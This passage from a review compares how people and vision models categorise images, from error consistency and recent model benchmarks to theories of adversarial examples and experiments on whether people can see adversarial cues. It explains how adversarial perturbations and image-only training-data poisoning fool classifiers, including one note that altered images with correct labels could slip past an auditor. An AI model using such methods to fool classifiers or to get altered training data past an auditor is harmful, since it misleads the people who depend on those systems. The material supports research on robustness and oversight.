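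A model's errors can therefore resemble people's on mildly distorted images but not on severely distorted ones. On heavily blurred or noisy images, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. Someone who had learned to predict such a network's errors on slightly blurred images would have little idea which heavily blurred ones it would get wrong.

Xu and colleagues also compared the wrong labels that people and models gave, which error consistency does not measure. If a person and a model both fail to recognise a blurred cat, both may label it "dog", or one may label it "dog" and the other "clock". Giving the same wrong label is better evidence of similar categories. On moderate distortions, several models matched people's wrong labels nearly as often as people matched each other's. When the researchers greatly reduced the contrast, people failed on the same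 pictures but rarely gave the same wrong label. High error consistency can therefore occur simply because some pictures contain too little information for anyone to recognise them.

Only four people labelled the pictures in each condition, and most of the models are several years old. The finding that no model approaches human consistency may not hold for newer ones.

### Accurate models that group things differently

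In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They drew their tasks from Gestalt psychology, which studies how people organise what they see into wholes and groups. In one task, the models named objects from 80 black silhouettes. In another, they picked the odd one out of three objects.

| | Silhouettes correct | Error consistency with people | Agreement with people's majority choice of odd one out |
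|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 | 53.8% |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 | 49.8% |
| SigLIP (a model similar to CLIP) | 83.8% | 0.365 | 45.6% |

The human figure for error consistency is the average over pairs of people. The odd-one-out figure is how often people's majority choice stayed the same in a repeat test.

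Thirty-four of the 45 models named more silhouettes correctly than people did, but only four of those were as consistent with people as people were with one another. Accuracy was a poor predictor of this consistency. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6 but much less consistent with people.

Eighty silhouettes are too few to rank the models reliably. The confidence interval would be more than twice as wide as the one Klein and colleagues found for 400 images, although it should be somewhat narrower because Athreya and Malladi compared each model with the average of ten people. Scores for pairs of people also varied widely, from 0.15 to 0.81.

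The odd-one-out task gives more direct evidence about categories because the correct answer is the one most people choose, so a model can't lose points by being better than people. GPT-5.5 matched that answer most often, at 56%, while a program that always picked the same position would have reached 39%. Claude Opus 4.6, which made the most human-like errors on silhouettes, scored barely higher than that program.

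Firestone would ask whether the models understood the task as people did. The task was to pick the object least similar to the other two, but the prompt didn't specify in what respect. A model might have compared colours where people compared uses, and a clearer prompt might have brought its answers closer to theirs. If so, the result shows that models and people differ in which similarities they use by default, rather than in which ones they can recognise.

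### A decade of picture descriptions

A model can make more kinds of error when it describes an image than when it labels one. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), Murlidaran and Eckstein compared nine vision-language models released between 2017 and 2025, using 100 everyday photographs and 100 film stills that showed complicated social situations. In one, a laughing nurse vaccinates a boy who yelps with pain. The 2017 model described "a young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man". A 2024 model mentioned the injection and the patient's reaction.

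Murlidaran and Eckstein counted objects that a model missed, misidentified, invented, or recognised but left out of its description. The older models often made these errors, especially on the film stills, and the 2017 model once invented a frisbee. In the newest models, all four kinds of error had almost disappeared, and the descriptions were about as good as the best human ones. An overseer should now see far fewer of the crude mistakes that made earlier models seem unlike people. The researchers didn't test whether people would make the mistakes that remain.

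One remaining difference was that even the newest models sometimes relied on different parts of an image than people did. The researchers tested this by covering about a third of each image at a time and checking how much the descriptions changed. For example, covering the left side might spoil people's descriptions while covering the right side spoiled the model's. This mismatch became less common over the years on film stills but not on everyday photographs. Each comparison used only three covered versions of an image, so the result for any one image could easily be due to chance.

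Such a mismatch is hard to spot from the description alone. Descriptions without any identified error scored 0.71 for similarity to the best human description, those with a mismatch in regions averaged 0.56, and those with missed, misidentified or invented objects averaged about 0.4. An overseer who reads only the output is therefore most likely to overlook the mismatch in regions, which is the one difference that has lasted.

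### Tasks that need a second look

A person can follow one rope through a tangle by moving their eyes along it. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents ActiveVision, a test made of 17 such tasks with five pictures each. In some tasks the viewer follows a path or counts separate regions, and in others they carefully compare shapes. The researchers designed the pictures so that no short description would be enough to answer the question.

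Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Giving GPT-5.5 much more time to reason made each answer nearly a hundred times as expensive but raised its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%. It also scored 2.4% without the pictures.

The models made systematic errors. They undercounted objects, missing a larger share as pictures became more crowded. On path-following tasks, they usually went wrong within the first step or two. When asked what differed between two panels, they missed at least 73% of the differences, often by answering that there were none. An overseer could learn these patterns and avoid using the models for such tasks, but would be unlikely to predict the patterns beforehand, because people find the tasks easy.

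Zhang and colleagues also let three models write and run their own image-analysis programs, which raised scores to between 24.7% and 50.6%. But the models couldn't reliably check the programs' results. In one maze, a model's program classified a shadowed hedge as a corridor and drew a route through it. The model accepted the route, although the mistake was visible in the drawing.

A low score on ActiveVision shows a lack of skill, but unfamiliar categories need not be the cause. A person who saw each picture for a fifth of a second would also undercount and lose track of the rope. The models typically convert an image into a fixed set of numbers only once, which may limit them much as a brief glance limits a person. By Firestone's reasoning, a low score caused by this limit would be a failure of performance.

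The scores date from July 2026 and don't cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, which may do better. Newer models have caught up with people on a different spatial task, Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, which involves drawing an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs of its rooms. Gemini 4 Carbon and people both scored 0.586, where random plans score 0 and perfect plans score 1. They could have earned the same score while making different mistakes, such as misplacing different walls.

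Newer models still fail some questions about everyday scenes. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents examples from a test of what people infer from a picture without conscious effort. One shows a long library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered that there was too little space in all three attempts. A few published examples can't establish how common such errors are, but they show that models from three companies can make the same error, which Elorian expects people to avoid.

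### What would show that the gap had closed

If a model's categories matched ours, its answers would differ from a person's no more than two people's answers differ from each other. The methods above suggest four tests:

- Researchers would choose at least 1,000 images at each of several levels of difficulty, and have many people label every image. At each level where accuracies were similar and well short of perfect, the model would be as consistent with people as they were with one another.
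- When the model and a person were both wrong, they would give the same wrong label as often as two people do.
- The model would agree with people's choice of the odd one out about as often as people's own majority choice repeats, which was 86% in Athreya and Malladi's data. This test matters most for models that rarely make mistakes, since they leave too few errors to compare.
- The match would hold on images that researchers had chosen to expose differences, including controversial stimuli, which they optimize so that two models confidently give them different labels.

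The four models that matched people on silhouettes passed a small version of the first test, at one level of difficulty. Even if a model passed all four tests, an overseer would learn little about its successor. Anthropic's next Opus model after Opus 4.6 named more silhouettes correctly, but error consistency with people fell from 0.589 to 0.329.

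## What non-robust features are and why models use them

The tests above can show that a model and a person group images differently, but not what the model responds to. Adversarial examples offer a clue, because an attack has to alter something the model uses. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that an adversarial example made for one model often fools others, which may even give it the same wrong label. This is a problem for the idea that attacks exploit accidental quirks of training, like the bugs that tests miss in a hastily written program, because unrelated quirks would be unlikely to coincide like that.

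In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed non-robust features to explain adversarial examples. In their theory, photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label. Models learn these patterns because they are useful, and attackers fool the models by reversing them.

### Useful, robust and non-robust

Suppose a classifier has to tell dogs from cats, where the label *y* is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A feature *f* is any rule that turns an image *x* into a number.

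- A feature is useful if the average of *y·f(x)* is above zero, which means that it tends to be higher for dogs than for cats.
- It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst allowed small change to every image.
- It is non-robust if it is useful but fails the second test.

A classifier might use two features to tell dogs from cats. A score for ear shape averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A score for a faint pixel pattern averages +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two scores separate the animals equally well. But an attacker who can shift either score by 0.3 can lower the average of *y·f(x)*, the score multiplied by +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, from 1 to 0.7 for ear shape and from 0.1 to −0.2 for the pixel pattern. The pixel pattern is called non-robust,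 and ear shape robust, because only the ear-shape average stays positive under attack.

If the two scores vary independently and follow bell curves, the best classifier adds the ear score to ten times the pattern score. Its accuracy compares as follows with that of a classifier that uses ears alone:

| | Ordinary images | After an attacker shifts one score by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ear shape only | 84% | 76% |
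| Ear shape and pixel pattern | 92% | 24% |

Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on the training images, so it favours the second classifier. As Ilyas and colleagues put it, a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. They analysed a general version of this example mathematically, but their main evidence comes from two experiments with real photographs.

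### Training without the non-robust features

The researchers mainly used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as "bird", "cat" and "truck". In the first experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images:

1. They produced a robust network by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples so that small changes to an image no longer change the answer.
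2. For each training image, say of a cat, they picked another training image at random. They adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the cat.
3. They labelled the result "cat" and trained a new network on such images in the ordinary way.

The random starting image has its own faint patterns, but they are unrelated to the label "cat", so only the features that the robust network uses should still predict the label.

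The table shows accuracy on the original test photographs, before and after attacks of two sizes. The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. An attack of size 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 0.009.

| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
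| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the robust network's features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Ordinary training on the changed images therefore produced a partly robust network. The third row shows that the features used to rebuild the images had to come from a robust network. The training data must be part of the reason networks are vulnerable, but it may not be the whole reason, since the new network was still far less robust than the one that supplied its features.

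### Training on labels that look wrong

In the second experiment, the researchers altered the training set so that only the non-robust features matched the labels. For example, they might change a photograph of a bird very slightly, so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then label it "cat". They did this to every image, trained a new network on the results, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

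In one version they chose each new label at random. In the other they always used the next class on the list, so birds were labeled "cat" and deer were labeled "dog". They also ran both versions on ImageNet photographs sorted into nine groups of animals.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
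| Altered images, next label on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person who learned the ten labels from the last of these training sets would call every bird a cat and get every test photograph wrong. The network got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers counted "cat" as the right answer for a bird, and so on down the list, the network got only 16.2% right. It had learned more from the invisible changes than from the animals and vehicles people see in the pictures.

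The random-label result is less secure than the next-label result. The attack may add a trace of something visible, such as a slightly more cat-like outline, and with random labels nothing else in the picture systematically contradicts it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a simple classifier on the random-label images using only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so visible traces could account for a good part of the 63.3%. With the next-label images it reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing. Every bird in that set is labelled cat, so the classifier mostly learns to call birds cats, despite any faint trace of cat in the images.

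The theory also explains why an attack designed for one network can also fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool one network. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by that network's adversarial examples, as would be expected if different networks tend to pick up the same faint patterns.

This makes training data harder to audit, as *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) explains. Because the labels are interchangeable, an attacker could leave them all correct and alter only the images. By the same reasoning as in the second experiment, a network trained on the altered CIFAR-10 photographs should give the wrong label that the attacker intended 43.7% of the time. An auditor would see ordinary pictures with the right labels.

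### Some adversarial examples are plain bugs

Nakkiran's main argument is that the feature theory explains only some adversarial examples. The usual way to build one is to change the image in whatever way most increases the network's confidence in the wrong label. To make a network label a dog as an aeroplane, that might include making the picture slightly bluer, since aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. This change uses a real pattern, but the same search also finds changes that increase confidence without matching any real pattern.

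To isolate the meaningless part, Nakkiran trained a target network and ten others that differed only in their random starting weights. Nakkiran then searched for changes that made the target predict a chosen wrong label while the other ten still predicted the right one. The table compares these changes with standard ones of the same maximum size.

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
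| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on true labels after training on the altered images with the next label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy on shifted labels after the same training | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new attacks fooled the target network just as well, but they rarely transferred to other networks. A new network trained on the altered images learned nothing that helped it classify real photographs. It learned to call birds cats, as a person given the same labels would have. An attacker can therefore find many changes that exploit only the quirks of one network.

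The standard attack in this table also did worse than in the original experiment. The new network scored higher on the shifted labels than on the true ones, so the visible animals influenced it more than the hidden patterns did. With a different way of limiting the attack, the network scored slightly higher on the true labels (33.2%) than on the shifted ones (27.3%). How strongly a network prefers non-robust features evidently depends on the details of the attack and the network.

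Nakkiran also built a case with no useful faint patterns. The task was to distinguish all-black squares from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a sensible rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A network trained until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, gave a different answer on nearly all test images after a change of 0.01. The network had been robust after a single pass through the data, and became fragile by memorising the wrong labels.

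Nakkiran makes a more theoretical objection, that the definition is vacuous. For any robust feature, one can construct another that has the same value on every real image but very different values on slightly altered ones. The definition above counts this second feature as useful and non-robust, so every collection of images has such features. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows contrived features, such as one that mixes a useful cue with a meaningless one. They reply that such features couldn't have produced their results, because an attack would have flipped only the meaningless part, and a network trained on the altered images would have learned nothing that worked on real photographs. The experiments therefore support a stronger claim than the definition expresses.

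The original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), accepted the rest of the criticism in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They say they never meant that adversarial examples can't be bugs, only that fixing the bugs would leave the useful features for attackers to exploit. Both sides agree that some adversarial examples come from bugs and others from useful features. Developers may be able to remove bugs with little downside by cleaning up labels or stopping training earlier, but removing useful features would probably lower accuracy somewhat.

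### Small pieces of things people can see

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation of a model can be both meaningful to people and faithful to what the model does. This conclusion is pessimistic for auditors, but it assumes that the features are entirely alien to people, when they may be fragments of something familiar.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish two possible kinds of non-robust feature. When a model classifies pictures of animals, a feature might respond to an artefact of the image collection that has nothing to do with the animal, or to a small part of the animal that looks meaningless in isolation, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They call features of the second kind entangled with robust ones.

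Their test combined the two earlier experiments. They trained networks on altered images with wrong-looking labels, so the networks should have learned only non-robust features. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt from a robust network, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing.

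| | Guessing | Trained with random labels | Trained with a fixed swap of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 21–23% | 11–14% |
| Nine groups of ImageNet animals | 11% | 24–31% | 22–24% |

The ranges cover robust networks of different strengths. The fixed swap is the stricter test because, as Goh showed, random labels let visible traces through. The fixed swap supports entanglement well on the ImageNet animals, but the CIFAR-10 scores are barely above chance. The method also can't identify particular features, so the dog's nose is only an illustration.

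Networks seem to share more of their robust features than their non-robust ones. Springer and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 images from one network's features and had an ordinary network classify them. It classified 58% correctly when the features came from another ordinary network, but 80% when they came from a slightly robust one. An overseer who has studied one network's non-robust features may therefore know less about the next network than the transfer of attacks suggests. Finding out whether people are at all sensitive to such features would take experiments on people.

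### More features than neurons

The explanations so far concern what is in the images, but another concerns how a network stores what it has learned. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of the neurons' activity, rather than its own neuron. For example, two neurons can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Because these directions are not perpendicular, activating one feature also changes the readings of the other two. This interference does little harm when few features are active at once, as is usual for natural images.

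An attacker can shift a model's reading for one feature by activating many overlapping features together. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. Nudging each of them by 0.05 in the direction that helps the attacker shifts the reading for "cat" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. Nudging "cat" itself by 0.05 would shift it by only 0.05. The combined change looks like noise to a person because it contains traces of 100 unrelated things.

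*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested this in small networks that compress artificial data and then reconstruct it. As superposition formed, vulnerability to attack more than tripled, and it closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension. Superposition lets such a network represent more of the data, so unlike the overfitting in Nakkiran's squares, it can remain the best solution even with unlimited training examples. The paper doesn't estimate how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

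Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that the influence also runs the other way in toy networks, where adversarial training reduced superposition. A robust network had about half as much interference between features as an ordinary one. They had no direct measure of superposition in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. It worked better on more robust versions of the classifier, which suggests they had less superposition. In the classifier's last stage, adversarial images also activated 2.8 times as many of these features as ordinary images did. They couldn't vary the amount of superposition in ResNet-18 to test its effect on robustness, so the causal evidence comes from toy networks.

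Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps to predict attacks. Their toy network received evidence for several classes, squeezed it through a smaller number of neurons, and named the class with the most evidence. Let **w**ⱼ and **w**ₖ be the directions that the network reads for the correct class *j* and the wrong class *k*, and let **W** be the matrix that turns the input into neuron activity. The most damaging change to the input is then proportional to

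**W**ᵀ(**w**ₖ − **w**ⱼ)

The predicted attack changes each part of the input according to how far that change pushes the neurons from class *j* towards class *k*. Attacks found by the usual search matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the network had as many neurons as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. The overlaps also affected how often attacks transferred between networks. The transfer rate was 5% when the training data left networks free to arrange their features differently, and 98% when correlations in the data forced almost the same arrangement.

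The evidence from real photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. With two neurons for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, an attack that changed the model's answer from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". But this network was only 59% accurate. With ten neurons, accuracy rose to 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded, so they must have exploited something besides these overlaps, perhaps interference in earlier layers. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but they haven't shown that it is necessary.

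Superposition also changes what it means to call a feature non-robust. For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature's robustness depends on the images and on which changes the attacker may make, whereas for Stevinson and colleagues the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features overlap with it. The second experiment is still hard to explain on this view, because a new network learned to recognise real photographs from the attacks. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the network could do this because the attacks contain mixtures of useful features, but they didn't test this explanation.

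### A "cat" region that fills the space of images

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how much of that space a network's categories take up. They started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network classified the image as a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times to sample the region that the network confidently classifies as "cat".

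One of their two measures of dimension, the participation ratio, uses the variance of the sample along each of its main directions:

participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

The participation ratio is 3 for three directions with equal variance and 36 / 18 = 2 for variances of 4, 1 and 1. It was about 3,060 for an ordinary network's "cat" region and about 10 for photographs of cats. The other measure, which uses the distances between neighbouring points, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. CLIP's regions were just as extreme, with more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and a prompt of random letters gave much the same result as "a photo of a bedroom".

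The researchers connect this to adversarial examples with a simplified model. They treat the region as an ellipsoid with *d* dimensions and a typical radius *R*, placed at random in a space of *D* dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the region is then approximately

(*D* − *d*) / 6 + max(0, √(*d*/6) − *R*)²

The 6 appears because two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. In the *D* − *d* directions in which the region is flat, an image has to cover that whole difference. In the other *d* directions, it only has to cover whatever lies beyond the region's radius. Salvatore and colleagues drew their radii from between 6 and 30, which makes *R* about 19.3. With *D* = 3,072, the formula gives:

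| Dimensions of the region (*d*) | Radius (*R*) | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.3 | 509 | 22.6 |
| 1,500 | 19.3 | 262 | 16.2 |
| 3,060 | 19.3 | 13 | 3.6 |
| 3,060 | 1 | 468 | 21.6 |

Two random images are about 22.6 apart, so a region with 20 dimensions is as far away as another random image. A wide region with 3,060 dimensions is much closer. The same holds for "dog", "truck" and every other category, so any image is relatively near all of them. The region in the last row extends in nearly every direction but is still too small to come near most images, so having many dimensions isn't enough.

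The model explains the trend better than it explains the actual size of attacks. The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. For a region with all 3,072 dimensions, the researchers' simulation gave a squared distance of about 50, or a distance of about 7, but the attacks they consider change each pixel value by at most 8/255, which moves an image by at most about 1.7. Measurements on real networks fit the theory better. For networks with the highest-dimensional regions, the squared distance from random noise to a region was almost zero, and distances from photographs were slightly shorter than those from noise. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, though even the most robust network's regions had about 250.

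The comparison with people is less fair than it appears, because the researchers drew the network's set from all possible pixel patterns but the human set only from photographs. People would also recognise drawings of cats, and photographs of cats with faint noise added. Noise can vary in all 3,072 directions, so in a strict sense the human "cat" region has 3,072 dimensions too. The photographs that a network correctly labels "cat" vary in about as few directions as those people label "cat", because they are mostly the same photographs.

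This objection weakens the measure based on neighbouring points more than it weakens the participation ratio. If a set has a variance of 1 in ten directions and noise adds a variance of 0.0001 in each of the other 3,062, the participation ratio rises only from 10 to about 10.6. But including drawings, cartoons and heavily distorted pictures could raise it further, and nobody has collected that set.

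Starting from noise also partly creates the link between short distance and high dimension. If a tiny change is enough to make a network classify noise as a cat, each sample stays close to its random starting point, and the samples keep the noise's enormous spread. A short distance therefore tends to produce a high dimension.

A simpler finding holds despite both problems. Ordinary networks are more than 90% confident that certain images are cats when people see only noise in them. Having only a short list of labels to choose from doesn't explain why the networks are so confident in one of them, though Firestone might point out that the list didn't include "noise".

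### Which failures could be foreseen

If Salvatore and colleagues are right, an overseer can be sure that an attack on an ordinary network will succeed but learns almost nothing from looking at the image, because every category is close to every image. The bug account is hardly more helpful. On that account, conditions such as wrong labels and overlong training make a network fragile, but each failure is specific to one network and may change when a developer retrains it.

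Useful patterns in the data make failures more predictable, even to an overseer who can't see the patterns, because different networks can learn the same ones. Based on Nakkiran's figure for standard attacks, an overseer could attack one network and expect roughly half of the successful attacks to work on a similar one. Ilyas and colleagues also expect random noise to disrupt non-robust features more than robust ones, which would make noisy cameras an obvious thing to test.

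Entanglement is the only one of these accounts under which someone might foresee a failure by looking. If a network recognises dogs partly by the texture of their noses, a person could watch for other objects with that texture, but only after someone had identified it.

Superposition gives the most precise forecasts, because anyone with access to a network's weights can calculate which categories overlap and how an attack on one will affect the others. In the networks that Stevinson and colleagues trained, the overlaps were also similar from one training run to the next. So far these forecasts cover deliberate attacks, and they work best in networks with too little capacity to be accurate. An overseer can't yet use them to predict which ordinary photographs a good classifier will get wrong.

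## Whether people can perceive the cues in adversarial images

If people could see what makes a network mistake a panda for a gibbon, an overseer could sometimes anticipate the error by looking at the image. Psychologists have tested whether people can see these cues by showing them adversarial images and asking them to pick labels. Two teams reached opposite conclusions, partly from the same data.

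### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with 1,800 people. They told most participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess those answers. The first set contained 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet, an influential early classifier, had labelled as familiar objects. For example, it had labelled a round golden blob a "bagel". People chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from another picture, and picked AlexNet's 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

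Someone might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" just because the blob is the colour of a bagel, so the second experiment offered the network's first and second choices. For the blob, these were "bagel" and "pretzel". People still tended to pick the network's first choice. In the third experiment, people chose from all 48 labels at once, and 88% of them matched the network more often than chance would predict. The figure was 90% when the researchers didn't mention a machine and just asked what each picture was. The remaining experiments used coloured static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with adversarial textures. In every experiment, at least 81% of people beat chance.

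Zhou and Firestone conclude that human intuition is a better guide to these errors than most researchers had assumed. They suggest that the networks' labels seem bizarre partly because people distinguish between resembling something and appearing to be it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but a classifier limited to fixed labels can't express the difference.

### Two ways to count agreement

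Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed these experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They pointed out that the 88% figure is the share of people who beat chance and doesn't show by how much they beat it. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels for each of 48 pictures will match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as beating chance, plus half of those with exactly one. By that method, 45% of people guessing at random would also be counted as beating chance.

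People in the experiment averaged just under five matches out of 48, or 10%. Of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels, with or without the story about a machine, none matched the network on even half the pictures. The table shows both measures for each type of picture.

| Pictures and choices | People who beat chance | Average agreement with the network | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
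| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns: 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static: which of 8 pictures fits a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: 9 other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch: 2 labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with adversarial textures: 2 labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

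Both sets of figures are right. The share of people who beat chance shows that most people pick up something related to the network's label. The average matters more to an overseer with one picture to judge, because it measures how often people choose that label. An overseer who relied on intuition to choose among the 48 labels would be wrong nine times out of ten. Consulting 160 people about a picture would help, though few overseers can do so. The network's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% by chance.

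Results also varied widely between patterns, which the averages don't show. One of the 48 patterns was labelled "chainlink fence" and plainly looked like one, but people did no better than chance on 21 others.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested how much the choice of labels matters. They took ten of the patterns and offered four labels for each. Half of the 200 participants chose between the network's label and three random ones, and agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. The other half chose between the network's label and three others that also suited the picture. For example, the network had labelled a fluorescent orange curve "volcano" with more than 99% confidence, and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". This group agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people rule out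 labels that have nothing in common with the picture and then guess among the rest.

This is a severe test, because the researchers picked the competing labels by eye to resemble the picture. The result shows that other labels describe the curve about as well as "volcano" does, not that "volcano" is a bad description. That is still a problem for an overseer, who would have to consider lighters and missiles too. Zhou and Firestone had already argued that real situations often narrow the options, as when someone suspects that an attacker has altered a speed-limit sign. But their own experiment with digits is the closest match to that case, and people in it were right only 16% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing.

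Agreement also depended on which picture people saw. The network was equally confident about several patterns for each label. When Dujmović and colleagues used the patterns that people considered least like the label, agreement fell below chance. They also generated new images that looked like static and asked people which of three images matched a given label. People performed at chance overall and did not reliably match any image to its label.

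Zhou and Firestone predicted that visible attacks that fool many networks would tend to produce pictures that resemble the target category. Dujmović and colleagues tested 20 pictures that fooled at least nine of ten networks. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternatives were random labels, but less often than chance when the alternatives were competing labels, so whether the prediction holds depends on which alternative labels people are given. Two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time.

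The two teams also disagree about the role of eyesight. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, but they attribute this to the limits of eyes and screens rather than a difference in concepts. Dujmović and colleagues think poor eyesight can't be the main explanation, because some attacks change an object's colour or turn it to an odd angle, and people see these changes clearly but ignore them.

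### A glimpse of an altered photograph

Most of the pictures in this dispute are bold patterns or obvious noise. Subtly altered photographs are harder to test, because people shown an altered photograph of a cat will answer "cat" whether or not they notice the change. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* describes a way around this problem. Thirty-eight people saw each photograph for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flashes of random black and white that interrupted their processing of it. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers designed each change to fool ten networks at once, after blurring the images roughly as the eye does. They altered pixel values by up to 32 of the 255 levels, which is visible but too little to mislead someone with time to look.

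Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so extra errors wouldn't show that people had responded to the same cue as the networks. The researchers therefore flipped each change upside down and added it to the same photograph as a comparison. The flipped change has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the parts of the photograph it was designed to alter. Flipped changes altered the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while unflipped changes succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

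People made more errors with the unflipped versions. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points, apparently from the same 38 people. The original experiment also included pictures for which both answers were wrong. When people saw an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and were asked whether it was a cat or a dog, they chose "dog" more than half the time.

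Flipping does not control for where the change falls in the picture. An unflipped change might hide the most important part, such as the cat's face, while a flipped one would miss it. Veerabadran and colleagues found signs of this when they removed the time limit for the cat and dog images. People still made errors on 13.5% of the unflipped versions and 8.9% of the flipped ones.

A short glimpse may also leave the brain too little time for feedback between its visual areas, which would make it work more like a network that processes an image in a single pass. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) reports that people and networks behave differently even in the first moments of seeing, when they should behave alike if feedback were the only difference between them.

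### Choosing between two nearly identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues ran three further experiments with no time limit and smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels. Each time, people saw two altered copies of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given object. Both copies had the same subject, so people couldn't use it to choose between them. The table uses cats as the example, but the researchers tested several objects.

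| The two pictures | Question | People | Bias in the networks' direction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat altered to be more cat-like, and the same cat altered to be less so | Which is more like a cat? | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
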